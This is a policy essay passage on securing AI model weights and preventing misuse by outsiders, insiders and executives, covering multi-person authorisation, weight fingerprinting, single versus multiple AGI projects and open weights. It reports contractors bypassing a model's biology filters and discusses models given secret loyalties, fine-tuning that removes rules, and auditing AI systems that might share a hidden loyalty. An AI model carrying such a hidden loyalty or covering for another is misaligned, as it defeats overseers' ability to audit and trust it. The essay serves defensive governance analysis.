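Guarding the weights doesn't necessarily prevent unauthorised use either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, and used them outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. If contractors could do this unnoticed, a senior executive with more permissions could probably do much more.

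### Three threats and four measures

These dangers are of three kinds: an outsider steals the weights, an insider tampers with the model, or executives or officials keep its full abilities for themselves. A measure that reduces one danger can make another worse. The table gives a rough assessment of four measures.

| Measure | Theft by outsiders | Tampering by insiders | Exclusive use by executives or officials |
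|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the weights | Helps greatly | Helps little, since insiders are already inside | Can worsen it by keeping overseers out |
| Reducing staff | Helps, because fewer people can be bribed or tricked | Mixed: fewer possible culprits, but fewer people to check their work | Worsens it |
| Requiring several people's authorisation and keeping logs | Helps, because one stolen password isn't enough | Helps greatly unless the approvers collude | Helps if the approvers don't depend on the leader |
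| Giving outsiders access through an interface | Adds a small risk | Helps a little, because outsiders may notice odd behaviour | Helps greatly if the leader can't cut them off |

Requiring several people's authorisation is the only measure that helps against all three threats. RAND includes it from the third level upwards, so companies have an ordinary security reason to adopt it. How much it helps depends on who the approvers are. Three vice-presidents the chief executive can dismiss would stop a thief who had only one person's password, but they might approve anything the chief executive wanted. A company worried about exclusive use would include someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor.

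Outside access conflicts with security less than it first appears, because a parliament's advisers can question a model through an interface without holding its weights. RAND's fifth security level isolates the weights but still allows production use. The remaining risk is that users could collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation, which RAND lists as an attack. This is easier to detect among five known institutions than among millions of anonymous customers. Limiting a model to trusted users already removes nearly all the expected harm from cyber misuse, so the developer gains little from excluding those institutions too.

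Reducing the number of staff with access is the hardest security measure to reconcile with dispersing power. It makes sense for direct access to the weights, but much less for using the model, reading its logs or seeing which projects get the most computing power.

### Security against the people in charge

Forethought argues that security must hold even against a company's most senior executives, who can demand whatever permissions they lack.

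Ordinary security programmes protect the company's property on behalf of its leaders, who write the policy, set the budget and decide who gets access. RAND's security levels cover insiders such as disgruntled employees, but its study considers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not tampering or the misuse of legitimate access. It therefore doesn't cover an executive who misuses the model on the company's own servers. At the fifth level, RAND recommends protecting executives from attack, which is sensible if the attacker is a foreign spy but doesn't help if the executive is the threat.

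Some of RAND's measures would still constrain leaders. At the fourth level, a company vets its investors and other people in positions of influence, protects its monitoring logs in hardware, and gives its security team the power to put security ahead of what others in the company want. A security chief with that power could refuse an executive's request for unmonitored access. But the executive might replace the security chief, so the power would need to come from the board or the law.

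Forethought proposes dividing the work so that no team controls a model's whole development, even after AI can do all of it. Several people would review any code used to build the model. Immediately after training, the company would also calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one weight did. It would store copies in several safe places and regularly compare them with a newly calculated fingerprint. If an outside auditor held a copy, an executive couldn't secretly alter the model and replace every copy of the original fingerprint.

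A fingerprint of a model's weights can't reveal a loyalty that someone built into the model before the fingerprint was calculated. It also doesn't show which model produced a particular answer. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights, and it now attaches digital signatures to all internal traffic to and from its models. The signatures have so far caught one harmless glitch. Anthropic designed the system to protect itself from sophisticated attackers. If outside auditors could run the same check on answers, a government could also confirm that the model advising it was the one the auditors had examined.

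Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, is a serious weakness in these safeguards. Technical staff do it often, and Forethought warns that it could produce a model that ignores the original rules. A company might lock away its official helpful-only model while an executive's trusted engineer made another in an afternoon. Forethought says researchers still need to work out how to defend against this.

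It also recommends realistic exercises in which a team tries to get hold of an unrestricted model and insert a secret loyalty. To test security against executives, the team would need to include one, or at least be able to issue orders in an executive's name. For example, it could order engineers who didn't know about the exercise to switch off logging for an urgent project. If most obeyed, the company would learn that its technical controls depended on its leaders' good intentions.

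These measures can slow research and create legal risks, and a company sometimes needs one person who can act at once. Anthropic might not have contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes if it had needed five signatures. But a company could let one person shut down a dangerous use while requiring several to approve new access. It could also exempt overseers from these shutdowns so that nobody can use an emergency as an excuse to lock them out. Forethought adds that the less a measure slows people down, the harder it is for a leader to justify removing it.

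### One project or several

Security is one of the main arguments for merging the leading AI companies into one national project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers such a merger to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Supporters of a single project can argue that it gives thieves fewer targets. Suppose three companies have equally good models and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model gets stolen is 27 percent. A single project would be more secure if its own chance of theft was below 27 percent. It could also draw on the government's best security, and with no domestic rival to beat, its staff might take more care over safety.

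Forethought replies that a single project would be a more tempting target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies. Forethought adds that regulation could restrain racing between the companies, and that a merger might lead China to speed up its own programme.

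The best argument against a single project is that it removes the rivals who could check it. Competing developers have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell good models to keep their customers. A single project could keep its best model private without losing sales. It would probably work more closely with the government, which is led by a single president. In its study of coups, Forethought adds that there might be nobody outside the project who understands secret loyalties well enough to audit it. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might share the hidden loyalty.

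A supporter of a single project could answer that good design would solve these problems. Courts, legislators and allied countries could oversee the project, and the law could require it to sell access. Forethought takes this seriously but points out that competing companies sell access to their models to survive, whereas a single project would do so only because a policy required it, and its leaders could reverse that policy once they had enough power.

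Forethought finds the effect of merging AI projects very unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It acknowledges that its authors aren't security experts and that several companies might be impossible to secure. The second point is a large concession, since RAND's experts couldn't agree on whether any system could seriously hinder the most capable states from stealing weights. If several companies can't keep their weights safe, the choice is between a concentrated project at home and a stolen model abroad, and it's hard to say in general which is worse.

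There is room for compromise between securing weights and spreading access. In one of Forethought's designs, a central project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which adapt them and sell access. In another, the companies stay separate, but the leader has to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one. That rule would limit how far ahead the leader could get. It would also create more copies that thieves could steal, though only of weaker models.

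Governments could also share a project, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores in what it describes as work in progress. If one country's president tried to take over the project, foreign partners could object even if his own officials were afraid to. But the country that housed the computers could lock its partners out, so the partners would need their own computers or copies of the weights. Every extra copy would need the same security.

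### Open weights as a counterweight

Publishing a model's weights is the opposite of isolating them. Its main attraction is that nobody can revoke access afterward. A government can order a company to switch off an interface, but it can't recall files that thousands of people have already copied.

Open weights also protect users' privacy. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people can run an open-weight model without sharing data with its developer. An opposition party could ask for advice on resisting an emergency decree without showing its plans to a company that depends on government contracts. A developer's interface can't easily offer the same privacy, because the logs that expose an executive's plot could also expose the opposition's strategy.

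Critics reply that the same privacy protects terrorists and criminals. NTIA acknowledges that open weights make misuse harder to monitor. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights can't take them back. This objection is decisive for skills that help only attackers, such as making a virus, but much weaker for legal and strategic advice.

Defenders of open weights could answer that developers should publish only older models that have passed safety tests. Open models trail the best ones by some months, but they guarantee everyone else a minimum level of AI capability. Without them, someone plotting to seize power could leave opponents with no advanced AI by cutting off every interface to closed models.

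The minimum access that open weights provide depends on hardware as well as the weights themselves. NTIA points out that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A government that couldn't recall the weights could still order the owners of those data centres to refuse certain customers. Open weights are therefore a much better safeguard for a court or a newspaper that can run them on its own computers.

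Capability thresholds may also limit the level of AI capability available to everyone. A model strong enough to help a court resist a power grab may also be strong enough to help someone build a weapon or attack an electrical grid, and the developer would then have to guard its weights. RAND's security levels exclude published models because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. Unless developers can remove the dangerous skills so thoroughly that users can't restore them, the most capable models will stay closed, and opponents of a power grab would have to rely on interfaces that someone else could switch off.
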